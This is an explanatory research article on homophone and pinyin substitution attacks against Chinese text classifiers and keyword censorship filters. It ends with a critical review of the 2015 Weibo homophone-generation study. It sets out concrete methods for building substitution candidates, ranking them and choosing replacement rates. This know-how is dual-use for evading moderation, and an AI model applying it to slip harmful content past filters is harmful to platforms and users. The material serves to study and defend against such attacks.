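# Homophone and pinyin substitution attacks on Chinese text classifiers

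## How Chinese is written, typed and read by a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a hotel review, or spam or not spam for a message. A homophone or pinyin substitution attack changes that label by rewriting a few words of a Chinese text so that they look different but sound the same, or nearly the same. To get the word 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish") past a filter, someone can write 拉基, which sounds the same but means nothing, or the Latin letters "laji", or just "lj". Chinese readers will usually work out the meaning, but a classifier trained on the normal characters often fails to. This is because Chinese characters show very little of their sound, and the classifier receives only the characters.

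### Characters, sounds and words

A Chinese character stands for one syllable and usually one unit of meaning. Each syllable has a vowel part, a tone (the movement of the voice's pitch) and usually an opening consonant. Mandarin, the standard language, has four main tones, which distinguish words just as consonants do: mā (妈) is "mother", má (麻) "hemp", mǎ (马) "horse" and mà (骂) "to scold". Pinyin is the standard spelling of these sounds in Latin letters, with a mark over the vowel for the tone. People often leave out the marks, and in this toneless pinyin all four words become "ma". They also shorten words to their pinyin initials, the first letter of each syllable, as in "lj" for lājī.

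Homophones are characters or words with the same consonants, vowels and tone. Near-homophones differ only in tone or in one easily confused sound, such as z and zh, which many speakers with regional accents do not distinguish. Sound-based substitution replaces a word or character with a homophone, a near-homophone, its pinyin or its pinyin initials. A word's candidate set is all the replacements that a given matching rule allows, and it is much larger if the rule ignores tone.

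A substituted Chinese character may share only the sound or only the shape of the original, whereas an English misspelling such as "folish" for "foolish" keeps most of the letters. For example, 项 (xiàng, "neck") and 像 (xiàng, "like") sound the same but look nothing alike, while 顶 (dǐng, "top") looks very much like 项 but sounds completely different. Some techniques that work in English also fail in Chinese because they change the meaning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts*, point out that dropping a letter rarely confuses an English reader, whereas dropping 不 from 不好 ("not good") leaves 好 ("good").

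Most Chinese words have two or more characters, and Chinese writers put no spaces between them. A program that needs words therefore has to find the boundaries, a step called word segmentation. Even experts disagree about where the boundaries are. *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Yao Ming reaches the final", which one standard collection of segmented text divides into three words (姚明 / 进入 / 总决赛) and another into five (姚 / 明 / 进入 / 总 / 决赛).

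### Typing by sound

Most people in mainland China type Chinese using pinyin. The user enters Latin letters, the software (an input method) shows a list of characters or words with that sound, and the user picks one. *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the list that one popular input method shows for "yi yi". It has more than a dozen entries, including 意义 (yìyì, "meaning"), 异议 (yìyì, "objection") and 依依 (yīyī, "reluctant to part"). The entries differ in tone because modern input methods do not normally require the user to enter tones.

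Input methods also accept initials, so typing "yyh" brings up 音乐会 (yīnyuèhuì, "concert"). Many also have an option to treat z and zh as the same sound. Anyone who types this way is already used to switching between characters, toneless pinyin and initials.

Typists can easily pick the wrong entry. *Spelling Error Correction with Soft-Masked BERT* (2020) reports that about 80% of Chinese spelling errors are homophones and attributes this to pinyin typing. For *CSCD-NS* (2022), Hu, Meng and Zhou collected 40,000 sentences from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and had native speakers correct them. Over 97% of the errors either sounded the same as the intended word or differed from it by one letter in pinyin. Liu and colleagues conclude that native speakers can understand a text with wrong characters as long as the sound is right or close, because they see such typos all the time.

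That is probably true, but an attacker's substitutions are often odder than real typos. Input methods rank their suggestions by context, and in 49.4% of the errors that Hu and colleagues found, the wrong word was a valid Chinese word. They contrast these errors with 错勿, a misspelling of 错误 (cuòwù, "mistake") from an older collection of learners' essays. It has the right sound but is hard to produce in its sentence with an input method. Readers are more used to seeing 异议 in place of 意义 than strings like 拉基.

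Readers also need time to mentally correct a wrong character. In *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tracked the eyes of 32 young adults who read sentences of about 20 characters without knowing that some contained errors. When a homophone of a different shape replaced the first character of a two-character word, total reading time on that word rose from 336 to 603 milliseconds, and reading time for the sentence rose from 2,581 to 3,021 milliseconds. A look-alike character with the wrong sound slowed readers slightly less (553 milliseconds on the word), and a character with a missing stroke slowed them much less (415 milliseconds).

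The readers answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly. This is limited evidence that they understood the altered sentences, because questions followed only a third of the sentences and the score combines altered and unaltered ones. The altered sentences also had only one wrong character in about twenty. Text with several wrong characters per sentence could be much harder to understand.

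### From text to numbers

A neural network classifier works with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Training adjusts the vectors and the rest of the model until the model's outputs fit the training data.

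In a character-based model, each character is its own token, so 意 and 异 have different ID numbers and different vectors even though both are pronounced yì. Training tends to give similar vectors to characters that occur in similar contexts. Nothing in ordinary training directly links characters that sound alike, though a model might learn a few such links from texts full of typos. Si and colleagues say that using pronunciation in Chinese "requires explicit pronunciation encoding".

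To isolate the effect, Si and colleagues also trained several versions of BERT, a language model that researchers first train on raw text and then adapt to a task such as classification. One version had a token for each character. Another converted every character to pinyin and built its tokens from the pinyin, so the model received the same input for homophones. Both learned from clean text to sort news titles into 15 categories. The researchers then replaced a growing share of the characters in the test titles with random homophones.

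| Characters sampled for replacement | Accuracy, character tokens | Accuracy, pinyin tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.10% | 63.28% |
| 7.5% | 63.09% | 63.28% |
| 15% | 58.96% | 63.28% |
| 22.5% | 50.91% | 63.28% |
| 30% | 38.33% | 63.28% |
| 37.5% | 25.20% | 63.28% |

The right-hand column cannot change, because a homophone produces exactly the same input as the original. The pinyin kept its tones, so a near-homophone with a different tone would have changed the input. The character column shows how much the ordinary model depended on seeing the exact characters. A few random homophones did little harm; at 7.5% the model lost about one percentage point. Most attacks in the research literature do more damage because they target the words that the classifier's decision depends on.

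Another problem with word-based models, which segment the text first and give each word a vector, is that many words are too rare for the model to learn well. Meng and colleagues ran Jieba, the most widely used segmentation program, on a standard Chinese corpus and found 50,266 distinct words, 48.7% of which occurred only once. Developers therefore leave rare words out of the vocabulary, and a typical model gives all the missing words one shared "unknown" vector. An invented homophone like 拉基 is likely to get this vector or be split into single characters. If the replacement is a real word, the model gets a vector for the wrong meaning, such as "objection" where the writer meant "meaning".

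A substitution can also break up the word after it. A simple segmentation program starts at the left, takes the longest word it can find in its dictionary, and repeats this from where that word ended. It splits the made-up phrase 垃圾本子 ("rubbish notebook") into 垃圾 ("rubbish") and 本子 ("notebook"). If the writer replaces 垃圾 with 拉基, which isn't in the dictionary, the program takes 拉 ("pull") alone, then 基本 ("basic"), and is left with 子, so "notebook" is lost even though the writer didn't change it.

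Latin letters cause a different problem. Most current language models use subword tokenizers, which keep common strings whole and split rare ones, so "laji" (rubbish) may become "la" and "ji". The model has vectors for these pieces, but it learned them mostly from English words, names and other foreign text, where they were unrelated to rubbish. Altıntaş and colleagues note that pinyin is rare in training data even though it is essential to daily communication.

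To measure how tokenizers affect performance, researchers trained 14 language models of about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that were identical except for the tokenizer. They tested the models on simple questions that native speakers had altered in realistic ways. When non-English questions were typed in Latin letters or on the wrong keyboard, accuracy fell by an average of 31% relative to the unaltered questions. This figure combines Chinese with other languages, so it is a poor guide to exactly how much pinyin lowers accuracy. A model that processed text as single bytes did comparatively well on pinyin. Increasing model size helped little. Among models with the same tokenizer, the average drop across all kinds of alteration was 26% at 300 million parameters and 22% at 7 billion.

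Unfamiliar splitting is probably not the main problem when the replacement is another Chinese character, at least for large models. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with official support for Chinese, on Chinese text split into single characters instead of its usual, often longer tokens. Its score fell from 77.8 to 74.2 on a test of general knowledge and from 78.8 to 76.8 on school mathematics. These drops were small, but the test left the characters unchanged, whereas a homophone substitution replaces them.

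### What counts as a successful attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues write the task down for Chinese text. A classifier f gives a text x the label y, so f(x) = y. The attacker looks for an altered text xₐ that meets two conditions:

- the label changes, so f(xₐ) ≠ y;
- a reader still recovers the meaning of x from xₐ.

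A program can check the first condition instantly, but people have to check the second by judging whether the message is still understandable. An attack that fails the second condition is pointless, because it is easy to fool a spam filter with an incomprehensible message.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns the label the attacker chose in advance, such as sports for a finance story. The two are equivalent when there are only two labels.

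Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate directly which words affect the output most. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the output, usually a label with a confidence score but sometimes the label alone. An ordinary user facing a platform's filter is in the same position, so black-box results are a better guide to practical risk.

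The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked texts whose label the attack changes. The rate depends heavily on which texts are counted. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack flips 720 of those. The success rate is 80% of the correctly labelled texts, or 72% of all texts. If the experimenter also counts the 100 texts that were already mislabelled as successes, it rises to 82% of all texts.

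Studies of spam and abuse filters often report precision, recall and F1 instead. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of items needing a flag that got one. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. One of Hu and colleagues' models for finding sentences with typos had a precision of 79.16% and a recall of 65.83%, for an F1 of 71.88%. When abusive messages get past a filter, its recall falls. If precision stays the same, F1 falls by a smaller proportion than recall, so F1 alone can understate an attack's effect.

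For the second condition, many papers use the perturbation rate, the share of a text's characters that the attack changed. Changing two characters in a text of twenty gives a rate of 10%. Liu and colleagues average the rate over successful attacks only, which leaves out texts that the attack altered heavily without changing the classifier's label. A low rate is a reasonable but rough sign that a text is still readable. In the eye-tracking experiment, every altered sentence had exactly one changed character, but the extra reading time on the word ranged from 79 milliseconds for a missing stroke to 267 milliseconds for a homophone.

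## How many replacements a sound allows

Mandarin has thousands of characters in everyday use but only about 1,300 syllables, so most characters share their sound with others. A guide to Chinese from UC San Diego counts 21 opening consonants, 37 endings and four tones, which could form 21 × 37 × 4 = 3,108 syllables, but many of these combinations do not exist. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives about 418 syllables without tone and 1,298 with tone. Counting tones only about triples the total because many syllables do not occur in all four.

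### Characters per syllable

Qian and colleagues put the number of commonly used characters at 3,500. That works out to an average of 2.7 characters per syllable if tone is counted and 8.4 if it is ignored. Excluding the original character, an attacker has an average of 1.7 replacements if the tone must match and 7.4 if it doesn't.

Longer character lists give more characters per syllable on average. *Characterizing Ranked Chinese Syllable-to-Character Mapping Spectrum* (Li, 2012) analysed a dictionary of 9,212 characters, which cover 1,280 syllables, or 412 if tone is ignored.

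| Character list | Characters | Mean per syllable with tone | Mean per toneless syllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common characters | 3,500 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| Li's dictionary | 9,212 | 7.4 | about 23 |
| All modern characters | about 13,000 | 10 | 31 |

Characters are spread very unevenly across syllables. In Li's dictionary, yì has 83 characters, including 意 ("meaning"), 易 ("easy") and 亿 ("hundred million"), while néng has only 能 ("can"). The 10% of syllables with the most characters have 33% of the characters.

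The mean number of characters per syllable understates an attacker's options, because an attacker starts from a character, and most characters share their syllable with many others. For example, bā has nine common characters and āng has one (肮, the first half of 肮脏, "dirty"), so the mean per syllable is (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5. But nine of these ten characters have nine options each and the tenth has one, so the mean per character is (9 × 9 + 1 × 1) ÷ 10 = 8.2.

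A syllable with n characters adds n characters to the count, each with n options. The mean number of options per character is therefore the sum of n² over all syllables, divided by the sum of n. This equals m + s²/m, where m is the mean number of characters per syllable and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much syllables differ in size. Li reports a mean of 7.4 and a standard deviation of 7.6, which gives 7.4 + 7.6²/7.4, or about 15 options per character, about twice the plain mean.

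About 98% of the characters in Li's dictionary have at least one exact homophone. The other 2% are the only characters for their syllables. There are 203 such syllables, or 16% of all syllables in the dictionary.

The figure of 15 is still too high for practical purposes, because a dictionary counts a rare character as much as a common one, and readers may not know how a rare character sounds. The 3,500 common characters are a better guide. AFPC's *Cliqué-tracé*, a reference list from the French association of teachers of Chinese, arranges them by sound. These are the counts for the first six toneless syllables in the alphabet:

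| Syllable | First tone | Second tone | Third tone | Fourth tone | Different characters in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| ai | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| an | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| ang | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ao | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| ba | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 18 |

Some characters appear under more than one tone, so the last column can be smaller than the sum of the others. Counting itself, a character in this sample has an average of 4.6 options if the tone must match and 12.5 if it doesn't. The sample has only six syllables, and adding ones shared by very many characters, such as yi, would raise both averages.

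Ignoring tone adds many more replacements for some characters than for others. 癌 (ái, "cancer") has two exact homophones in the list, 挨 and 呆. Ignoring tone raises the total to twelve, including 爱 (ài, "love") and 矮 (ǎi, "short"). For 肮, it adds only one character, 昂.

### How the choices multiply

In a two-character word, an attacker can replace either character or both. If the first character has k₁ options and the second has k₂, counting the original character in each case, there are k₁ × k₂ combinations. One of these is the original word, so the word has k₁ × k₂ − 1 altered forms.

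Suppose a matching rule allows three characters (垃, 拉 and 啦) for the first half of 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish") and four (圾, 机, 鸡 and 基) for the second. This gives 3 × 4 − 1 = 11 altered forms, not counting the original. If the rule ignores tone, it might add 辣, 蜡 and 喇 to the first set and 几, 级, 记 and 计 to the second. Doubling each set in this way more than quadruples the number of altered forms, to 6 × 8 − 1 = 47.

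Real sets can be much larger. Li's dictionary has 43 characters for jī, 34 for jí and 48 for jì, a total of 125 not counting the third tone. With the same three options for the first character, 垃圾 has 3 × 43 − 1 = 128 altered forms when the tone must match. With six options for the first character and 125 for the second, it has 6 × 125 − 1 = 749.

Using the wrong average causes a larger error for words than for single characters, because the options for each character multiply. The plain mean of 7.4 gives about 54 altered forms for a two-character word. With 15.2 options per character, the number is about 230, if the two characters are picked independently and at random from the dictionary.

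The attacker can also replace a character with its toneless pinyin or the first letter of that pinyin, which adds two options to each set. The first example then has (3 + 2) × (4 + 2) − 1 = 29 altered forms instead of 11, including "la鸡" and "l圾".

The numbers multiply again if the attacker wants to change several words in a message. Two words with 47 altered forms each give 48 × 48 − 1 = 2,303 altered versions of the message. A black-box attacker would have to submit every version to the classifier to try them all, so attack programs usually test only some.

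### Spicy chicken

Chinese internet users often write 垃圾 as 辣鸡 (làjī, "spicy chicken") as a joke. 鸡 is an exact homophone of 圾, but 辣 has the fourth tone and 垃 has the first. A rule that requires matching tones will therefore produce 拉基 and 啦机 but never 辣鸡. Dropping the tone requirement adds 辣鸡, since both words become "laji".

Researchers' own substitutions also use characters with different tones. *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a test set of disguised offensive posts, gives the example of 贺楠仁 (hè nán rén) for 河南人 (Hénánrén, "people from Henan"), where the first character has a different tone.

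There is some evidence that readers notice differences in tone less than differences in vowels. *Native and non-native lexical processing in Mandarin* describes an experiment in which native speakers saw two characters one after the other and decided whether they sounded identical. They found it extremely difficult to say no when only the tone differed, as with 区 (qū) and 去 (qù). Pairs with different vowels, such as 气 (qì) and 去 (qù), were easier.

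This makes it plausible that a replacement with the wrong tone still reminds readers of the original word. But the participants only had to compare two characters, which is easier than reading an altered message and working out a word that isn't there.

### Sounds that speakers merge

An attacker can widen the set further by treating easily confused sounds as the same. The usual pairs are z/zh, c/ch, s/sh and n/l at the start of a syllable, and an/ang, en/eng and in/ing at the end. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the merger of n and l as common in some dialects.

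Merging two sounds pools their characters. If tone doesn't matter, 肮 ("ang") has only two options in the common list, including itself. If "an" and "ang" also count as the same, it has 2 + 11 = 13. Some syllables belong to two merged pairs. For example, "zhang" would also match "zang", "zhan" and "zan", each in up to four tones. Syllables such as "ba" and "ji" gain no options.

Merged sounds also provide replacements for characters that have no homophones. 能 (néng, "can") could become 嫩 (nèn, "tender") through en/eng or 冷 (lěng, "cold") through n/l. These are harder to decode than 辣鸡 because the reader has to correct both the tone and a consonant. They are probably easier for people who merge the two sounds, so a replacement that works in one region could puzzle readers in another.

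### Characters with several readings

Some characters have more than one pronunciation, so they belong to more than one candidate set. *Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a list of 614 such characters with 1,337 pronunciations, an average of just over two each.

These characters add replacements, but many are bad ones. The common list includes 厂 and 广 under ān because both have that reading in rare uses, but almost every reader will read them as chǎng ("factory") and guǎng ("wide"). If a program replaces 安 (ān, "safe") with 厂, the replacement is correct according to the dictionary, but readers are unlikely to understand it.

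The original word can cause the same problem. In 银行 (yínháng, "bank"), the second character is read háng, but on its own it is more often read xíng. A program that looks up the characters one by one may choose xíng, ignore the tone and propose 银杏 (yínxìng, "ginkgo"). To avoid this, the program has to look up the pronunciation of the whole word.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also built an attack on these characters, but it changes their labelled readings and leaves the text the same. They labelled each character with its reading, gave each reading its own vector and then swapped one reading for another. Accuracy fell by 11.6 to 28.7 percentage points across eleven sentiment classifiers and three sets of reviews and posts. Someone posting on a platform couldn't use this attack, because an ordinary classifier that receives only characters would get the same input before and after it.

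### Pinyin and initials

A Chinese word can be written in Latin letters in only a few ways, but the reader may have many possible words to choose from. Apart from differences in capitals and spacing, 垃圾 has one toneless pinyin spelling, "laji", and one pair of initials, "lj", and other words share both.

Pinyin syllables can begin with any of 23 letters (all but i, u and v), so tens of thousands of two-character words share 23 × 23 = 529 two-letter strings. With 30,000 words, the average string would stand for about 57 of them. "lj" could also mean 逻辑 (luójí, "logic"), 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand"), 立即 (lìjí, "immediately") or 邻居 (línjū, "neighbour"). Using only first letters also merges z with zh, c with ch and s with sh, so "zz" could be 政治 (zhèngzhì, "politics"), 组织 (zǔzhī, "organisation") or 种子 (zhǒngzi, "seed").

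Full pinyin is much less ambiguous than abbreviated pinyin. Two toneless syllables can combine in 418 × 418 ways, or about 175,000, which is more than the number of two-character words. Some spellings, such as "yi yi", still have many meanings. Longer abbreviations are less ambiguous than short ones, because three letters allow 12,167 strings.

Readers understand "lj" because they know the abbreviation and because the sentence rules out most alternatives. In 这游戏真lj ("this game is really lj"), "rubbish" makes more sense than "neighbour". Readers may be unable to decode a new abbreviation in a sentence that gives few clues.

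### Choosing from a large set

A larger candidate set contains more ways to fool a classifier, but it also has more replacements that readers can't decode. Attackers therefore need to rank the options. They can prefer common characters, replacements that form a real word or fit the sentence, or sounds that are closest to the original. These criteria often disagree, as some possible replacements for 垃圾 show:

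| Replacement | Sound | Same tones | Both characters common | Existing phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 邋羁 | lājī | yes | no | no |
| 拉基 | lājī | yes | yes | no |
| 辣鸡 | làjī | no | yes | yes, "spicy chicken" |
| 那鸡 | nàjī | no | yes | yes, "that chicken" |

Ranking replacements by closeness in sound alone would put 邋羁 level with 拉基 and ahead of 辣鸡, even though 辣鸡 is the one people use. Many readers would struggle with 邋羁 because they rarely see 羁 (jī, "bridle"). Ranking only by whether the result is a normal phrase isn't enough either, because 那鸡 ("that chicken") is normal Chinese and a reader might think the writer means a chicken.

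Attackers also have to limit how many characters they replace. Xiao and colleagues took their homophones from a dictionary and replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence. They found that replacing more made sentences hard to understand, while replacing fewer did not disrupt the text enough.

Ranking the candidates makes the attack easier to predict. A word may have 749 altered forms, but if only ten are easy to read, most writers will use those ten. A developer who ranks the candidates the same way can add the most likely ones to a blocklist or to the classifier's training data. The size of the candidate set is therefore an upper limit on the number of useful replacements, which is probably much smaller.

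### False matches in filters that use sound

A filter can avoid listing all these spellings by converting each message to toneless pinyin and searching for "laji". This rule catches 拉基, 辣鸡, 邋羁 and every other combination with the same sounds. It also catches harmless text, such as a restaurant's advertisement for 香辣鸡腿 (xiānglà jītuǐ, "spicy chicken legs"), because the pinyin contains "laji".

The match 辣鸡 crosses the boundary between two words, 香辣 ("spicy") and 鸡腿 ("chicken leg"). The filter could avoid this by segmenting the text first and comparing only whole words, but it would then miss some attacks, because substitutions often break segmentation. It would also still flag a menu that lists 辣鸡 as a dish.

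Merging sounds makes the problem worse. If the filter treats n and l as the same, "laji" also matches 那几个 (nà jǐ gè, "those few"), a very common phrase.

Ignoring tone also makes a filter flag more innocent messages. For a rough estimate, suppose a filter has a blocklist of 1,000 two-character words with different toneless pinyin, and that all 418 syllables are equally common. A message of 20 characters has 19 neighbouring pairs, and each pair has a 1,000 in 175,000 chance of matching a blocked word by accident. That is about 0.11 false matches per message, so the filter would flag roughly one innocent message in ten. If the tones also had to match, it would flag about one in ninety. Real syllables are far from equally common, so the true rates could be quite different.

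A classifier that receives both the characters and the pinyin has a better chance of distinguishing harmless text from insults. Guo and colleagues asked the language models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B to judge 500 real social media posts, half of them inoffensive. Adding toneless pinyin next to the original text, however, raised the number of inoffensive posts wrongly flagged from 6 to 9 out of 250 for GPT-4o and from 37 to 39 for Qwen2.5-32B.

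These increases are small, but the researchers chose posts that contained sound-based substitutions, and the inoffensive ones were mostly wordplay or typos. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often added pinyin would cause false alarms in ordinary messages, which contain no substitutions and would match only by accident.

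## Puns against keyword filters, and the Weibo study of 2015

Chinese internet users were writing homophones to get past keyword filters long before researchers used homophones to attack classifiers. A keyword filter blocks any post that contains an exact match for a string on its banned list. If 和谐 (héxié, "harmony") is on the list, the filter blocks a post containing 和谐 but allows one containing 河蟹 (héxiè, "river crab"), because the two words share no characters.

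### River crabs

"River crab" is probably the best-known of these puns. The government under Hu Jintao presented censorship as part of building a "harmonious society", so users joked that a deleted post had "been harmonised". When censors blocked "harmonious" too, users switched to "river crab". The first characters of the two words are exact homophones, but the second characters differ in tone (谐 has the second tone and 蟹 the fourth), so the pun is a near-homophone, like "spicy chicken" for "rubbish".

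A fixed pun works only until the platform adds it to its keyword list. Readers also have to learn it, and by the time most of them know it, the censors do too. Some users moved on from "river crab" to 水产 (shuǐchǎn, "aquatic product"), which doesn't sound like "harmony".

*The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, 2013) describes Weibo's sudden deletion of posts containing one such coinage. The study followed about 3,500 users who often posted on sensitive topics. Some of them wrote 兲朝 for 天朝 (tiāncháo, "Celestial Empire"), using a variant character that looks as if it contains the word for "bastard". On most days in August 2012, Weibo deleted no more than six of their posts with this spelling. On 22 August it deleted 14 within several minutes, including some that were weeks old. The researchers think a censor had probably just discovered the word and ordered a search for it.

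The researchers also tested the filter by posting banned words. Weibo refused some posts outright, held others for a manual check and showed others only to their author. Writing well-known banned words in Latin letters didn't get them past the filter. Weibo held a line of toneless pinyin for more than five hours because it contained "falun", from the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. It also hid a post containing "cgc", the initials of the activist Chen Guangcheng.

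### Choosing homophones at random

*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) presents a program meant to avoid the weakness of fixed puns by being able to choose a different homophone each time.

The researchers first had to guess which words Weibo banned. They took 4,441 censored posts from Freeweibo, a website that collects them, and 11.7 million posts from Weibo's public feed. They extracted every string of two, three or four characters from the censored posts and dropped any that appeared fewer than ten times in the two collections combined. They scored the rest by tf-idf, which is high for strings that are frequent in one text but rare in the wider collection. The keywords were the top 10% of these strings plus 43 popular search terms from Freeweibo.

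This gave 422 keywords, which occurred in 608 combinations. For each combination the researchers used the most recent censored post, so they had 608 posts to alter. A string can be typical of censored posts without being on Weibo's list, so some of these keywords may never have triggered a filter.

The program generates a replacement in four steps:

1. It groups all the characters in the public posts by toneless sound, which gives 12,166 characters in 419 groups.
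2. It ranks the characters in each group by how often they occur and gives each one a percentile, with the most common near 100.
3. It combines characters that have the right sounds and scores each combination by adding up the percentiles.
4. It keeps the 20 combinations with the highest scores, leaving out the original word, and picks one at random.

For 政府 (zhèngfǔ, "government"), if 正 (zhèng) were at the 98th percentile for its sound and 夫 (fū) at the 90th, 正夫 would score 188. Combinations with rare characters score lower, and the program discards them. It doesn't check whether the result is a real word, and many results are meaningless.

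If a keyword has four or five characters, the program uses only the first or second part of the replacement. Long strings rarely appear by chance, so Weibo could block all the homophones of a long keyword with almost no effect on other users. Strings of two or three characters appear by chance much more often.

Because each replacement is chosen at random, the censors gain little from discovering one. If they have blocked m of the 20 candidates, a new post has a (20 − m)/20 chance of getting past the list, so blocking the first candidate stops only 5% of later posts. But Weibo could rank the candidates the same way and block all 20 at once. That would also block many innocent posts containing the same strings, and the method relies on this deterrent more than on randomness.

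### What happened to the posts

In the first experiment, the researchers posted all 608 original posts and their 608 altered versions from 12 new Weibo accounts. They used a separate account to check every minute which posts were visible, and followed each post for 48 hours. During the experiment Weibo blocked four of the 12 accounts and froze two. These are the outcomes according to the paper's table:

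| Outcome | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Never visible to others | 56 | 32 |
| Removed while the account was still active | 31 | 177 |
| Lost with a blocked or frozen account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |
| Total | 608 | 608 |

After 48 hours, 55.4% of the altered posts and 53.6% of the originals were still visible, a difference that is not statistically significant. Without the originals for comparison, the attack would have seemed to work on more than half of the posts.

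Altered posts were slightly more likely than unaltered posts to appear at all, 94.7% against 90.8%. Even this gain is uncertain, because the paper's table implies that 32 altered posts never appeared, while the figure in its text is 46. If 46 is correct, the gain would be less than two percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

The main result is that altered posts lasted three times as long as the originals, an average of 3.94 hours against 1.3 hours. These averages cover only the posts that Weibo removed from active accounts, 177 altered posts but just 31 originals, and leave out the 195 originals that disappeared with their accounts. The account closures may also have shortened the originals' average, because the researchers could count only removals that happened before an account was shut. The paper doesn't say when the accounts were shut or how the two kinds of post were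 divided among them.

Homophones also had little chance to help in this experiment, because Weibo refused only seven of the 608 original posts at the moment of posting. It refused ten of the altered ones. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that Weibo was lenient because the accounts had no followers and many of the topics were out of date. More recent posts were indeed more likely to be removed, whether altered or not. A test using the day's most sensitive news would have been much more informative.

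### What readers understood

For the second experiment, the researchers hired 22 native speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three people read each altered post, which gave 1,824 readings. The readers knew that homophones had replaced some of the words, and they had to find the replacements, guess the originals and say whether they had difficulty understanding the post.

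| Result | Share of readings |
|---|---|
| Reported no difficulty | 97.2% |
| Found at least half of the replaced words | 65.8% |
| Found all the replaced words | 33.8% |
| Guessed at least half of the original words | 59.8% |
| Guessed all the original words | 29.6% |

The paper's main claim is that most readers understood 99% of the posts, meaning that for 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of the three readers reported no difficulty. But readers recovered all the original words in fewer than a third of the readings, even though the scoring accepted part of a word as correct. Many probably understood the general topic but missed some of the censored words, which are often the point of the post.

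The researchers argue that the test was harder than real life because the posts were old and the readers didn't follow the people who had written them. That is a fair point, but the instructions also made the test easier by warning readers about the homophones, which someone scrolling through Weibo would have to notice on their own.

### Would blocking the homophones cost too much?

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimate that checking the replacements by hand would take more than 15 hours of work per keyword per day. The calculation has three steps:

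- An average keyword's replacements matched 5,510 of the 11.7 million public posts.
- Weibo users wrote about 100 million posts a day, which would give 47,000 matches a day.
- At 50 posts a minute, a censor would need 940 minutes, or 15.7 hours, to read them.

If Weibo instead automatically blocked every post matching any of the 422 keywords, it would stop nearly 20 million innocent posts a day, about 20% of the total.

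Zhu and colleagues assumed a reading speed of 50 posts a minute to argue that Weibo must rely on automation, since reading all 70,000 new posts a minute would take 1,400 censors at any one time. The assumption is realistic. Four former censors told reporters that each had to get through at least 3,000 posts an hour, or 50 a minute (Taipei Times, 2013). They said that about 40 censors worked on an average day and that the office handled about 3 million posts every 24 hours, close to the 2.9 million that 40 people would read working around the clock at that speed.

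With 40 censors on duty at any time, Weibo had 960 hours of labor a day, so the 15.7 hours needed for one more keyword would take up less than 2% of it. All 422 keywords would take about 6,600 hours, nearly seven times what Weibo had, and would require roughly 1,000 censors on top of its 150. At the reported wage of 3,000 yuan (US$490) a month, the extra censors would cost about half a million dollars a month, which is a lot for one office but not obviously too much for one of China's biggest internet companies.

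The number of matches is less certain. The paper's text gives 5,510 as the average per keyword, but its pseudocode divides the matches by the number of replacements, which would make it the average per replacement. In that case, checking all 20 replacements of a keyword could take up to 20 times as long. On the other hand, the 20% figure counts a post twice if it matches two keywords. The average can also hide large differences between strings. If a few very common strings cause most of the matches, Weibo could block the rare ones automatically and check only the common ones by hand.

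Weibo also wouldn't have to check every match, so the estimate is best read as the work needed to check them all. Weibo could start with users who had broken the rules before, or with posts that were spreading quickly. Zhu and colleagues found that users with more deleted posts tended to lose new ones faster. They also found that Weibo usually deleted all the reposts of a banned post within minutes of each other, so a censor might need to find only one copy. In the 2015 experiment, Weibo removed 177 altered posts without any special effort against the new method.

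### Homophones on the blocklist

The argument also assumes that a platform won't block innocent posts on a large scale. For the most sensitive words, platforms have accepted blocking some innocent posts. China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship, describes a scrambled egg recipe that users reportedly couldn't post on Weibo in 2018. According to its *CDT Weekly, April 2-9*, the instruction to wash the pan contained 洗净平 (xǐ jìng píng), which sounds much like the name of China's leader, Xi Jinping (Xí Jìnpíng).

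In July 2022 Weibo announced a campaign against homophones and deliberate "typos" (Gao, 2022, *China's Weibo bans sound-alike expressions used to evade censorship of banned words*). Around the same time, leaked documents from Xiaohongshu, another social media platform, showed that its moderators had found 546 nicknames for Xi Jinping in two months. Language Log's *Typos as a means for circumventing censorship* reproduces this account.

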